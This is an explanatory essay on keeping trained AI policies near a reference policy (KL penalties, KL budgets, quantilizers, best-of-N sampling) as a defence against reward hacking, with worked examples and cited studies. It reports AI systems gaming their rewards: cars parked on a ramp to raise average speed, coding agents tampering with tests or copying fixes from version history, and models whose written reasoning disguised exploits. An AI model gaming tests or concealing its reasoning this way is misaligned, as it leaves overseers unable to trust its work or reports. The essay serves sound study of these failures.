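# Regularization toward a reference policy as a soft whitelist of behaviour

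## Policies, reference policies and lists of permitted behaviour

Regularization toward a reference policy trains an AI system to earn reward without drifting far from behaviour that people already know. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. A chess program has a policy over moves. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reference policy is a second policy that the designers trust or at least understand, often a model that imitates people. Training either penalizes the new policy for departing from the reference or stops it from departing beyond some limit. The reference therefore works rather like a list of permissions, where common behaviour incurs little penalty and rare behaviour is heavily penalized or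 ruled out.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the actions that led to high scores. The algorithm increases the expected return, J(π, R), which is the average reward under the function R over everything the policy π does and every situation it gets into, usually with later rewards counting for less. Nobody has to specify how to get the reward, which is the method's main attraction and also the source of its problems.

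### A traffic controller that parks its cars

Designers can seldom write down the reward they want. A video site may care whether its viewers are better off but can measure only how long they watch. So training optimizes a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward the designers want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true reward.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a case that later work has reused. In a simulation, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. A fixed model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the policy chooses only the acceleration of the rest. The designers want short commutes but train on a proxy, the average speed of the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic on the highway, while larger networks learned to stop their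 cars on the ramp and keep them there.

Suppose nineteen cars are doing 30 metres per second on the highway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 25, so the average speed is 25. If it never merges, the other nineteen stay at 30, the waiting car stays at 0, and the average is 28.5. Never merging therefore gives a higher average speed, which is the proxy, but the passenger in the waiting car never gets to work.

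Pan and colleagues tested nine such proxies in four simulated settings (traffic, epidemic control, blood-glucose control and an Atari game). With five of the proxies, more capable policies got lower true reward. With four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at some threshold of network size, so watching the smaller networks gave little warning.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which it calls the base policy. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Average speed meets this condition because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive in the ordinary way. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the trained policy with less true reward than the reference policy had,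 that is, when J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for the true reward R. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training on the exact negative of the true reward, where the results would be terrible but the proxy was never a good one. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre result does not count as a hack.

The definition lets the proxy and the true reward disagree by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely reaches, such as a ramp with a permanently parked car on it. Most of the case for staying near a reference policy is that the proxy has been shown to be reliable only on familiar behaviour.

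Hacks can come from the environment as well as from a badly chosen measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, where the scoring may be sensible but a glitch lets the agent skip the challenge, though it notes that the line between the two is fuzzy. Pan and colleagues found such a glitch in their Atari game. They rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

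### Banning one bad action at a time

Suppose the designers try to fix the problem by banning cars from stopping on the ramp. The best-scoring behaviour that remains is almost the same as the one they banned. A car that crawls up the ramp at walking pace obeys the rule, blocks the merge for nearly as long, and in the example above raises the average speed slightly above 28.5.

The "nearest unblocked strategy" problem takes its name from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote for Arbital, an explanatory website. In the article's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness comes to plan on giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that is on nobody's list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Each patch works until the system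 becomes more capable and has more options, and then the optimum is a strategy just outside what the patches forbid.

The article is undated, but MIRI's notes to Yudkowsky's talk *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016) cite it, so it probably existed by about then. The idea is older than the name. In *Corrigibility*, a paper about AI systems that accept correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered adding a penalty for deceiving the programmers and rejected it. They argued that the penalty would only give the agent a reason to search for odd ways of influencing people that fall outside the formal definition of "deception". They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. MIRI announced the paper on 18 October 2014 in the post *New paper* (2014).

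According to Arbital, the argument needs three conditions. First, a system must be searching for any way to reach a goal, so that it keeps searching when one route is closed. Second, the range of options must be too rich for anyone to describe all those close to the banned one. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check by hand that no other square does the same job, but no such check is possible with drugs, traffic or computer code. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value, since with one they could tell the system to avoid everything bad.

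A commenter on the article, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, accepts nearly all of this but sees the problem as a reason to avoid altogether any design that maximizes an explicit quantity minus an ad hoc penalty. He thinks such a design is plainly doomed and that nobody sensible will build one. Yudkowsky replies that the alternatives will probably turn out to maximize something over a rich space as well.

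Current language models trained by reinforcement learning support much of the prediction. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against a test harness with three known holes: an object that passes as equal to anything, an early exit from the program, and a configuration file that tampers with the tests. The pass rate on these flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. When the researchers blocked holes, the models exploited whatever gaps still gave reward. In *Maco-RL* (2026), one coding agent read the fix in the project's version history, another copied a finished implementation from a build folder, and a third found the code in a parallel directory. The developers had to remove each kind of source.

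Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built patching into a training loop. They wrote 72 simulated institutions with rules to obey and outcomes to score, 32 of them modelled on real regulations with the historical fixes removed. A language model proposed plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the next prompt, and any later plan that broke a patch earned nothing. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed, against 43% for the same model prompted repeatedly with the patches but never trained. New patches redirected the search toward subtler loopholes, and the process did not settle. The set-up favours this result because a plan earned extra reward for beating the best score so far while obeying every patch, though a legislature facing clever lawyers is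 in much the same position.

Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not enough. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), system prompts that prohibited the known exploits delayed and reduced them in all four base models but did not eliminate them in any. The models' written reasoning often disguised what they were doing.

Blocking works better when it changes what an agent can reach. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that language-model agents had an exploit rate of 6.5% in ordinary test environments and 0.8% in hardened ones, while task success differed by no more than half a percentage point. Stronger isolation of the evaluation helped most, followed by restricting file access. The models had not been trained against the hardened environments, so these results don't show how long the protections would last under an optimizer. Still,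 restricting file access differs from listing forbidden tricks because it specifies what the agent may touch and closes off everything else.

### Permission lists, hard and soft

Whitelisting is the usual answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Instead of allowing every conceivable policy except a list of bad ones, Arbital recommends keeping an AI inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies". From here on, a hard list means an explicit set of allowed actions, with everything else blocked whatever its reward. Its advantage is that it blocks actions nobody thought of, which a ban would let through.

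The drawback is that somebody has to write the list. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints on a learning agent just move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints, and a list of permitted actions is a constraint. A short list makes the system useless. A longer one has to use broad entries, and an optimizer can search within those for behaviour the list's writer did not intend. Even a small set of ordinary actions can leave room for this. The traffic controller could only speed up or slow down, and every value it used was one that a careful driver uses daily, so a hard list of permitted accelerations would still have allowed it to park the car.

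Rules written by people for people have the same weakness. A comment under the post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules explicitly allowed damaged warships to swap places with the fuel tenders in the rear, but players had done this only in desperation. Eurisko built a fleet around the manoeuvre. The tournament directors changed the rule, and by Lenat's account the change opened more loopholes than it closed. One allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

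A reference policy can supply permissions without anyone writing them down. For example, a model of human play gives a tiny probability to a move that human players almost never make. A soft whitelist uses these probabilities to allow or penalise each behaviour by degree. It applies the ratio π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s), or π_ref(a | s) alone, where a hard list would check whether the action is in a set, and it becomes more restrictive as the reference probability falls.

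Regularization toward a reference policy takes four main forms. A KL penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between a behaviour's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference. A ratio cap limits that ratio directly, so that with a cap of ten, something the reference does once in a million tries can happen at most once in a hundred thousand. A support limit rules out whatever the reference practically never does and lets the policy pursue reward freely among the remaining behaviours. Imitation of human data takes the reference from records of what people did, so human precedent determines what is permitted. This last form is a choice of reference, and designers usually combine it with one of the other three.

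"Soft whitelist" is an analogy, and the technical literature mostly speaks of regularization or behaviour constraints. The analogy can mislead in two ways.

A whitelist suggests that someone reviewed and approved each entry, whereas a model of human behaviour assigns high probability to whatever people commonly do, including speeding and flattery. Arbital observes that when a lucrative practice becomes illegal, people very often shift to a similar one that is barely within the letter of the law, so a faithful imitation of people would treat some loophole-hunting as normal. In the *Maco-RL* test of coding agents, reading a project's version history was cheating, but programmers do it routinely, and almost any reference policy trained on their work would permit it.

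Regularization does not forbid behaviour that is unlikely under the reference policy. A penalty still allows a rare behaviour if its reward outweighs the penalty, and a cap on the probability ratio still allows the behaviour to become more frequent. Low probability also doesn't show whether a behaviour is harmful. A brilliant proof is improbable under a model of ordinary mathematicians, and so is a catastrophic action under a model of ordinary engineers.

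A hard list of permitted behaviour fails when an entry covers more than its author imagined. Regularization toward a reference policy, which acts as a soft list, fails when harmful behaviour is already likely under that policy, can be assembled from steps that are likely under it, or scores so high on the proxy that the penalty for unusual behaviour hardly matters. Which of these failures appears first as the optimizer gets stronger?

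## The KL penalty as a price on unlikely behaviour

The KL penalty is used to keep a language model near its reference policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with rewards learned from people's judgements, calls it the most popular regularizer in the field as of 2026. If training finds the best policy under the penalty, a one-line formula gives that policy's probability of every behaviour.

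For a trained policy π and a reference π_ref, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where y runs over everything the policy might do, which for a language model means every possible reply to a given prompt. The average runs over the trained policy's own behaviour. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat, and a behaviour that has become ten times likelier contributes 2.3 nats whenever the policy produces it.

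Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over replies drawn from π, r is the proxy reward, and β is a positive number that fixes how much reward one nat costs.

### Origins in sequence models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took this objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. They trained a neural network to predict the next note of a melody and used a frozen copy of it as the reference. They then trained a second network with rewards for following rules of music theory and a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. They used both the rules and the reference because hand-written rewards were often unreliable and networks trained only on data produced melodies that wandered. Listeners found the melodies from the combined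 method significantly more pleasing than those of the original network.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the penalty to large language models. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was trained against that reward model. The penalty kept the output varied and the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the labelers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. With no penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote things like "easily easily easily!"

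A bug in the same project showed that the penalty does little to control content. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Flipping the reward alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the penalty still kept the model close to the reference policy, so the output was fluent and as bad as possible.

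Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries as the reference. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. One of their two reasons for the penalty was to keep the policy's output similar to the reward model's training data. This is the previous section's argument that a proxy has been shown to be reliable only on familiar behaviour.

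### The best policy under the penalty

Since KL divergence is an average over π, the whole objective is a single average of r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Put this into the objective and π_ref cancels, leaving

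β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

For any two behaviours a and b, the formula gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

The odds start where the reference put them, and a difference in reward shifts them exponentially.

If a policy always does something that the reference does with probability p, its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), because only one term of the sum remains. The divergence is 2.3 nats for behaviour the reference produces one time in ten, 9.2 for one in 10,000, and 13.8 for one in a million. With β = 0.1, the penalties in reward are 0.23, 0.92 and 1.38. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds 0.23, so behaviour at one in a million is penalised only 50% more than behaviour at one in 10,000.

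Trained models fall short of the optimum, π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated π* for a small model with a known reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy got significantly less reward than π* at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

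### A coding agent that can tamper with its tests

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, and its reward depends on a test suite. Under the reference policy, it writes an honest fix with probability 0.30, fails with probability 0.6999, and tampers with the tests with probability 0.0001. The reward is 0 for failure and 1 for an honest fix, and β is 0.1.

If tampering also earns 1, both successful behaviours gain the same factor, exp(10), so the odds of tampering against an honest fix stay at 1 to 3,000. Failure nearly disappears, so tampering rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000. But tampering might earn more than an honest fix, for example if the reward counts passing tests and honest fixes tend to leave a few failing. The table gives the optimum for different amounts of extra reward for tampering.

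| Extra reward for tampering | Honest fix | Tampering | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.96% | 0.03% | 1.2 nats |
| 0.50 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.4 nats |
| 0.80 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 4.5 nats |
| 1.00 | 12.0% | 88.0% | 7.9 nats |
| 1.50 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.2 nats |

The agent is equally likely to tamper or be honest when the extra reward equals β ln 3000, or 0.80. Raising the extra reward from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the probability of tampering from 5% to 88%. Designers who measured tampering only at 0.5 would have little reason to expect this increase.

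Instead of charging for divergence, the designers could impose a KL budget, a maximum that the divergence may not pass. With a budget of 1 nat, the most often the agent can tamper is the q that solves

q ln( q / 0.0001 ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / 0.9999 ) = 1,

which is about 15.5%. That ceiling holds however much tampering earns, but it is high for something the reference does once in 10,000 tries. If the reference did it once in a million tries, the ceiling would still be about 9.5%. Nor can the designers simply tighten the budget, because raising the honest fix from 30% to certainty costs ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. A budget just large enough for a reliably honest agent is also large enough for one that tampers 18% of the time.

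Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximizing a KL-penalized reward is equivalent to playing against an imagined opponent who can change the rewards within a limit. If the opponent takes Δ(y) off the reward for behaviour y, the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference must not exceed 1 (β here is the inverse of theirs). The opponent can therefore take at most β ln(1/p) off the reward for a behaviour of reference probability p, so the price can also be interpreted as the opponent's largest possible reduction. Under any change within the limit, a policy earns at least its penalized score.

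The penalty for tampering is 0.92, so it protects the designers if the proxy overstates the value of tampering by less than that. If tampering is worthless and the proxy gives it a reward of 2, the error is more than twice the penalty.

### Equal rewards leave the odds alone

The first row of the table is a case of a general result. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states it for training in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Such a checker may accept some wrong answers. At the KL-penalized optimum, for any positive β, the relative odds of any two accepted answers to the same prompt are the same as under the reference. Training therefore raises the probability of being accepted but doesn't change the proportions of right and wrong answers among those accepted. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches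 the reference restricted to accepted answers, which is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference until the checker accepts an answer.

A soft whitelist works best when the reward is pass-or-fail, because no exploit can then earn more than an honest pass. The agent therefore stays in the first row of the table however weak the penalty is. A hard list that allowed both editing code and editing tests would not give this protection, since an optimizer could settle on whichever was easier to find.

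The result requires that the reference give every answer some probability, that the checker reject no correct answer, and that all accepted answers earn the same reward. Training must also either reach the exact optimum or proceed by steps that multiply each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. Real training adjusts weights that all prompts share, often with little or no KL term. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, this weight sharing pushed exploits both above and below the predicted rate.

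After training, the coding models of Beigi and colleagues, described earlier, passed far fewer of the complete tests and more of the flawed ones. Filtering alone cannot cause this, because it never lowers the probability of an honest answer that earns full reward. Either the exploits earned more reward than honest code, or training did not behave like a filter.

Many studies measure the share of exploits by pooling accepted answers across prompts and reporting the fraction that are wrong. That fraction can rise even under perfect filtering, because training adds the most accepted answers on prompts where the reference seldom succeeded, which gives those prompts more weight in the total. In Li and colleagues' environment, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 0.057, though the share did not change on any single prompt.

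### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand the penalty. The reference is the prior and π* is the posterior. The evidence is the assumption that the reply is optimal, and its likelihood, given a reply y, is exp(r(y)/β).

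Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimum is the distribution of texts the reference would write, given that the text is inoffensive. A neural network usually cannot represent this distribution exactly, so training approximates it with the closest one the network can represent, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps rather than a single reply, so the formula also covers long tasks.

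On this reading, β sets how strong the evidence is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one treats the evidence as certain. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses this separation. It first defines a target distribution that is based on a checker's verdicts and preserves the original model's diversity, then trains a model to match it.

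People may disagree about whether the posterior is desirable. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. That is a serious failure for a model meant to represent the range of things people write. For an agent with a job to do, it might be exactly right if the reward were correct, so staying close to human text would be useful only as protection against mistakes in the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* leans toward the posterior, on the ground that people mostly want such training for purposes where the reward should not be maximized without limit.

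The Bayesian reading does not make the penalty safer against a bad reward. At β = 0.1, a reward of 2 for tampering and 1 for an honest fix counts as evidence favouring tampering by a factor of 22,026. The probability of tampering under Bayes' rule is then 88%, the same as before.

### Costs over a whole episode

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. By the chain rule, the divergence of a whole reply is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Jaques and colleagues already wrote their objective this way, with a penalty at every musical note.

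Because of the chain rule, an agent cannot reduce the KL penalty by splitting an unusual act into steps. If tampering takes four steps, and the reference takes each with probability 1 in 10 given the steps before, the total penalty is about 9.2 nats (2.3 per step), the same as for a single act of probability 1 in 10,000. If the reference is very likely to take each step given the steps before, the penalty for the whole sequence is small, whatever the sequence leads to.

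A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large total over a long reply. At 0.01 nats per token, a thousand-token reply reaches 10 nats, enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 replies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to watch the total. They add that a policy can copy the reference for any length of time without adding to the divergence, then use up the whole limit when departing from the reference brings the most reward. Their agents, given a limit on total divergence from the language model Mixtral per episode, used much of it in the first few replies.

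### Fixed penalties and fixed budgets

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing, in continuations of about 24 tokens. At 6 nats, a policy can always write a continuation that the reference would write once in 400 tries.

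For summarization, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used fixed values of β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. How strict these values are depends on the scale of the reward, which the paper normalized to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's own output. At β = 0.03, a reply that the reference policy produces 10,000 times less often than another becomes equally likely once its reward is 0.28 higher, less than a third of a standard deviation. Even a small reward model error in favour of a strange reply could therefore outweigh the penalty.

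Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem. Once their agent found a strategy with enough reward, the fixed penalty was "swamped and ignored", and a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning anything. They switched to a network design that keeps the divergence within a set budget. The optimum under a budget has the same exponential form as before, but β is set so that the divergence equals the budget, so the penalty per nat rises as the available rewards rise. In the test-tampering example, an extra reward of 1.5 raises tampering to 99.9% under the fixed penalty and to at most 15.5% under a budget of 1 nat.

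Designers can also stop training when the divergence reaches a threshold. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early in this way.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over what the trained policy does, whereas KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over what the reference does. Lambert calls the first one the reverse KL, but Brekelmans and colleagues call it forward, so it is safer to go by the formula than the name.

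Suppose the coding agent raises its probability of tampering from 0.0001 to 0.10 and scales everything else down in proportion. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then 0.60 nats, mostly because tampering became a thousand times more likely. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.10 nats, nearly all from doing ordinary things slightly less often. If the reference never tampered, the first would be infinite and the second would still be about 0.10, so only the first penalizes new behaviour according to how rare it was under the reference.

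Lambert shows that ordinary supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate people, minimizes the second direction, KL(data ‖ model). This penalizes the model heavily for missing things that people do and only lightly for adding things they never do. Even if the imitation is close to the person and the policy is close to the imitation, the policy may be far from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a short example in which a trusted person never performs some act, while the imitation and the trained policy both perform it with the same tiny probability. The imitation is close to the person and the policy is identical to the imitation, yet the divergence of the policy from the person is infinite.

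### Why not a simpler distance?

Total variation distance is a more intuitive measure of how far apart two policies are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, or equivalently the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one policy into the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that a budget on this distance fails even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy, because the resulting policy raises probabilities above the reference's only for actions that are optimal for the proxy reward.

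The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy within the budget raised the probability of a suboptimal action, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase the reward without increasing the distance, so the policy would not be the best. Moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the budget wherever it goes, so an optimizer will always move it to whatever scores highest.

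In the coding example, suppose tampering earns a reward of 1.01 and an honest fix earns 1. With a total variation budget of 0.10, the best policy moves 0.10 of probability from failure to tampering. Tampering rises about a thousandfold, to 10.01%, and the honest fix stays at 30%. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, the extra 0.01 of reward raises the odds of tampering against an honest fix from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 2,700. If the reference never tampered, the total variation budget would still allow 10% tampering, but no policy with finite KL divergence could tamper at all.

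That last protection requires a probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so every text it could write has a finite KL penalty, and a large enough reward error can outweigh it.

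## Quantilizers and other caps on how much a behaviour's probability may rise

Unlike a KL penalty, a cap on the probability ratio holds however much reward the proxy gives. The best-known policy with such a cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough result instead of seeking the best one. A plain satisficer could build a second machine that maximizes, because that would also produce an acceptable result. A quantilizer avoids this as long as the reference policy almost never builds such machines.

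### Sampling from the best tenth

A q-quantilizer, where q is a fraction such as 0.1, ranks all behaviours by proxy reward and keeps the top ones, up to the point where their reference probabilities add up to q. It then chooses among these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the reference imitates a human stock trader, a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the best-scoring tenth of what the trader might do. With q = 1 it copies the reference. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that picks the best-scoring behaviour the reference ever produces.

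No behaviour becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Restricting the choice to the top portion divides each reference probability there by q, and everything below the stopping point gets zero. Only the behaviour b at the stopping point needs care, since it may fit only partly. If the behaviours ranked above it have total reference probability A, then b gets what is left, (q − A)/q. The count stopped at b because A + π_ref(b) was at least q, so b's share is at most π_ref(b)/q. For every behaviour y, then,

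Q(y) ≤ π_ref(y) / q.

Now let c(y) be the harm that behaviour y does, measured however you like as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(y) c(y) = E_ref[c] / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If the trader does $50 of unnoticed damage per decision on average, the 0.1-quantilizer does at most $500 on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the damage consists of, but it requires that the harm depend only on the act itself, and not on how many others are doing the same thing. If an act is harmless when one trader does it and ruinous when ten thousand copies of a program do it in the same minute, the trader's record is no guide to the harm the program would do.

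Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's for every non-negative cost function. This condition amounts to capping the ratio of each behaviour's probability to its reference probability at 1/q, because a policy that made some behaviour a more than 1/q times likelier would violate the condition for the cost function that equals 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. The best policy under this cap raises the probability of the top-scoring behaviour as far as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

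The theorem suits designers who trust their reference policy but know nothing else about which behaviours are harmful. A designer who also knows that editing the test files is harmful, for example, can do better by forbidding it outright and keeping the rest of the top tenth.

### When the hidden part of the reward is good

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats the true reward as the sum of the proxy and an implicit reward, which the designers left out of the proxy. It assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. Carey defends this assumption in a forum post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make.

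If the implicit reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. If k is 2, a 0.1-quantilizer that earns a proxy reward of 90 has a guaranteed minimum true reward of 70, while a 0.01-quantilizer that earns 100 has a guaranteed minimum of −100. The stricter selection therefore raises the proxy reward by 10 but lowers the guaranteed minimum by 170.

The guarantee weakens when the proxy can also underestimate behaviour. If there is a limit to how bad the implicit reward can be but no limit to how good, Carey proved that either pure optimization or pure imitation has the best worst case, and a quantilizer between them never does. With no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. A quantilizer discards most of the reference's behaviour, including any good that the proxy failed to count. If a government minister's decisions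 cause, on average, 100 units of uncounted harm and 101 of uncounted benefit, imitating the minister does slightly more good than harm, but a 0.1-quantilizer may cause 1,000 units of harm and has no guaranteed share of the benefit. MIRI lists among quantilizers' weaknesses that they do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

### The cap applied to the coding agent

Under the reference policy, the coding agent from the previous section tampered with its tests once in 10,000 tries and wrote an honest fix 30% of the time. If tampering scores highest and honest fixes come next, a 0.1-quantilizer takes all 0.0001 of the tampering probability and fills the remaining 0.0999 of its 0.1 share with honest fixes. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.1% tampering and 99.9% honest fixes.

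That 0.1% holds whether tampering earns slightly more than an honest fix or a million times more, because the quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards. The quantilizer also limits tampering more tightly than a KL budget does. It diverges from the reference by 1.2 nats, almost entirely because it writes honest fixes more reliably, and a KL budget of 1.2 nats would have allowed 18% tampering.

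A cap always implies a KL budget, because the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios and a cap of 10 keeps each of them at or below ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The reverse does not hold, since a budget of 1 nat let the probability of tampering rise about 1,550-fold.

A cap does not protect against an exploit that people commonly use. If the reference policy looks up the answer in a project's version history in 10% of tasks, and doing so scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will do it every time.

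### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N behaviours from the reference, scores them with the proxy and returns the one with the highest score. It also caps the rise in any behaviour's probability at a factor of N, because it can return a behaviour y only if it has drawn y, and the chance of drawing y at least once in N draws is at most N · π_ref(y).

The cap puts the KL divergence at no more than ln N, but the true value is lower. Give each behaviour a rank u between 0 and 1, its position in the reference's distribution of scores, so that u is uniform under the reference. The best of N uniform draws has density N·u^(N−1). The average of ln u under that density is −1/N, so

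KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-N sampling draws N behaviours from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its KL divergence from the reference is log N − (N − 1)/N nats when no two behaviours tie, and at most that when some do. This comes to 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of the reference distribution both raise a behaviour's probability at most tenfold. With no ties, the quantilizer diverges more, by 2.3 nats, but its behaviours also rank higher, on average at the 95th percentile of the reference distribution against the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-10 returns a behaviour from outside the top tenth 35% of the time.

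The table compares the policies for the coding agent when tampering earns 1.5 more than an honest fix.

| Policy | Honest fix | Tampering | Failure | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 0.01% | 69.99% | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0 | 9.2 nats |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 nats |
| Best of 10 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.1 nats |

Sampling can also approximate a quantilizer. One can draw 1,000 behaviours from the reference and pick one at random from the best 100. By the same counting argument, no behaviour becomes more than 1,000/100 = 10 times as likely as under the reference. A cap of a million needs at least a million draws for every decision, so one would then want to train a network to do the selecting. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one participant called the question of how to train a quantilizer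 an open problem. The *Quantilization* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, likewise describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something practical to build. This is too pessimistic for small caps, since anyone who can sample from the reference and score the samples can already approximate a quantilizer this way.

### Long tasks and rare disasters

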